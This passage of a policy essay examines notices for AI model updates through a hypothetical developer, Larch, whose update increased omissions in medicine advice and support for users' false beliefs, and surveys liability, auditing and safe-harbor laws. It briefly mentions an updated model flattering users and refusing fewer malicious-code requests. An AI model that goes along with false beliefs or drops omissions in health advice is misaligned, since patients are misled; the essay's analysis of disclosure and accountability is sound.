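The last row of Larch's table is important because it gives the range, so a hospital can see that support for false beliefs may have more than doubled. Many companies would write "no significant difference" there instead.

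The notice does not make the update acceptable. At the measured rates, 100,000 answers about medicines would include 2,000 more omissions than before. If Larch could reasonably have corrected this before releasing the update, the notice would not excuse the design.

Few patients would read the whole page, and a software business would need more technical detail than it contains.

| Reader | What should come first | What else the notice needs |
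|---|---|---|
| Patient | "Do not stop or change a medicine because of an answer here. Ask your clinic." | The clinic's telephone number and a button for keeping the old version |
| Hospital | The change in medicine advice and which patients it affects | Results by age and language, sample conversations, the reason for the update and a contact at Larch |
| Software business | Version names, dates and the rise in format errors | Examples of broken replies, changed settings and the date when the old version closes |

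Patients should see their version of the notice when they ask about a medicine, since an email from two weeks earlier will be of little use by then. If the hospital keeps its patients on the old model, it can wait until it switches to tell them about the change. The software business must decide what to pass on to its own customers, because Larch does not know who they are or what they use the product for.

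### Do people read notices?

There is good evidence that most people ignore standard terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement. The evidence about product cards in the *Sterling* case suggested that professionals can miss notices too.

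Evidence about notices of AI updates mostly concerns trust. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, which suggests that users will not always notice a decline themselves. It also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that merely telling users about an update can help restore their trust after a failure. A notice alone could therefore restore trust in a model that is no better.

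A notice can still help people who never read it, because a hospital's safety team can delay an update for thousands of patients, and a journalist or researcher can publicize a problem. Companies should therefore write the full notice for these expert readers and give everyone else a short warning when it matters. They should not treat sending a notice as evidence that anyone agreed to the update.

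### Who chooses the tests?

Larch could have left the medicine row out of its table. Developers have a reason to publish tests that their new version passes, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that voluntary transparency can mislead when developers select favorable information to share.

A developer would find this harder if it had to repeat the same core tests for every update and explain any it dropped. Outsiders could choose some tests and keep the questions secret, as organizers of machine learning competitions do. Rane suggests that courts ask who supplied the test data, whether it represented real use, and whether the developer had removed unpleasant examples. *Pitfalls* would let courts compare a defendant's documentation with that of similar developers, so a missing sycophancy test would stand out if every competitor had one.

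Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to have independent audits every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits begin in 2028, with rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. But auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards for catastrophic risks, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company that never promised to test for flattery could pass.

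### Could a detailed notice help attackers?

Criminals could learn from a notice that a new version refuses fewer requests for malicious code, or even which wording works. Most of the changes in Larch's notice would be useless to an attacker, so this risk is a reason to withhold only particular details. A developer can publish the kind of fault and who should take care, and keep the prompts that trigger the fault private until it has been fixed. *Pitfalls* proposes giving regulators complete documents and the public redacted ones.

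Keeping changes secret also protects less against attackers than it seems to, because they can compare two public versions themselves with the simple methods that researchers use. Most patients and small clinics cannot make that comparison.

### Why a developer may prefer not to look

Finding a fault can create a duty to act on it. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares AI safety logs to the radios that let tugboat operators hear storm warnings. Once the warnings were available, operators had a duty to use them, whatever the custom of their industry. A developer that discovers a harmful effect and neither corrects it nor warns people risks having its own records used against it in court.

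*Pitfalls* quotes legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a possible design fault in an email, an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. Companies have lost cases, including *Grimshaw v. Ford*, over such records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

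Most US courts already treat a developer as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed, so it gains little by skipping an obvious test. It has more reason to skip a wider search for effects that nobody has thought of. Suppose, for illustration, that such a search costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would cause $20 million in harm. The search would prevent $1 million in expected harm, so it is well worth doing. But if courts would hold the developer liable for an unknown fault only 10% of the time, it expects to pay $100,000 if it doesn't search, which is less than the search costs. If it had to pay for the harm every time, searching would be cheaper.

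Legislators could also require developers to look for an update's behavioral effects. *Pitfalls* distinguishes rules about what a developer may do with AI from rules about how the developer must work, such as duties to assess risks, monitor models after release and report incidents. Uncertainty can be a reason to delay the first kind of rule, but it is a reason to adopt the second kind, which produces the missing evidence. However, a developer with a duty to test can still run only the tests required.

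Honest developers may gain from openness even without new rules. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes from case studies of other industries that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. This is plausible for a company that acts on what it finds, but the reasoning doesn't extend to one that publishes a fault and leaves it uncorrected.

### When a safe harbor becomes immunity

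A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 encourages testing through a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. A company can defend itself against the state attorney general if it discovered its violation through testing, including tests in which people try to make the system misbehave (DLA Piper, 2025). The defense applies to the state's enforcement of that law, so an injured user may still have a separate claim.

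*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protection for outside testers and auditors too, provided they disclose problems responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. The protection would cover lawsuits and the loss of their accounts, but would not be blanket immunity.

Other proposals protect developers from liability to people their products injure. Senator Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give developers immunity over professional uses of AI if they publish certain documents. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. Lummis's office argues that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly.

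The bill is weaker on updates. A developer has 30 days after an update to revise its documents, and if it misses that deadline, it loses immunity only if the failure causes harm after the deadline. If an update on March 1 injured a patient on March 20, the developer could apparently remain immune even though its model card still described the old version. A developer that released a new version every month might never have an accurate card for the version in use.

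Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. A developer that had not acted intentionally or recklessly would only need to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report. Even these conditions would not apply if the developer did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated. That exception would cover many updates, and the less a developer examined an update, the fewer differences it would foresee.

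OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB3444 and Anthropic opposed it (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Munis that the bill offered "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement. The Illinois Senate sent it back to a committee in May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). In Congress, by contrast, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

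A better safe harbor would protect developers that look for faults without denying compensation to injured people. If Larch found the problem with medicine advice through its own tests, reported it promptly and corrected it, the state could waive penalties, and courts could refuse to treat the tests as proof of negligence. Larch would still have to compensate anyone the update had injured, and it would lose the protection if it found the fault and did not report it.
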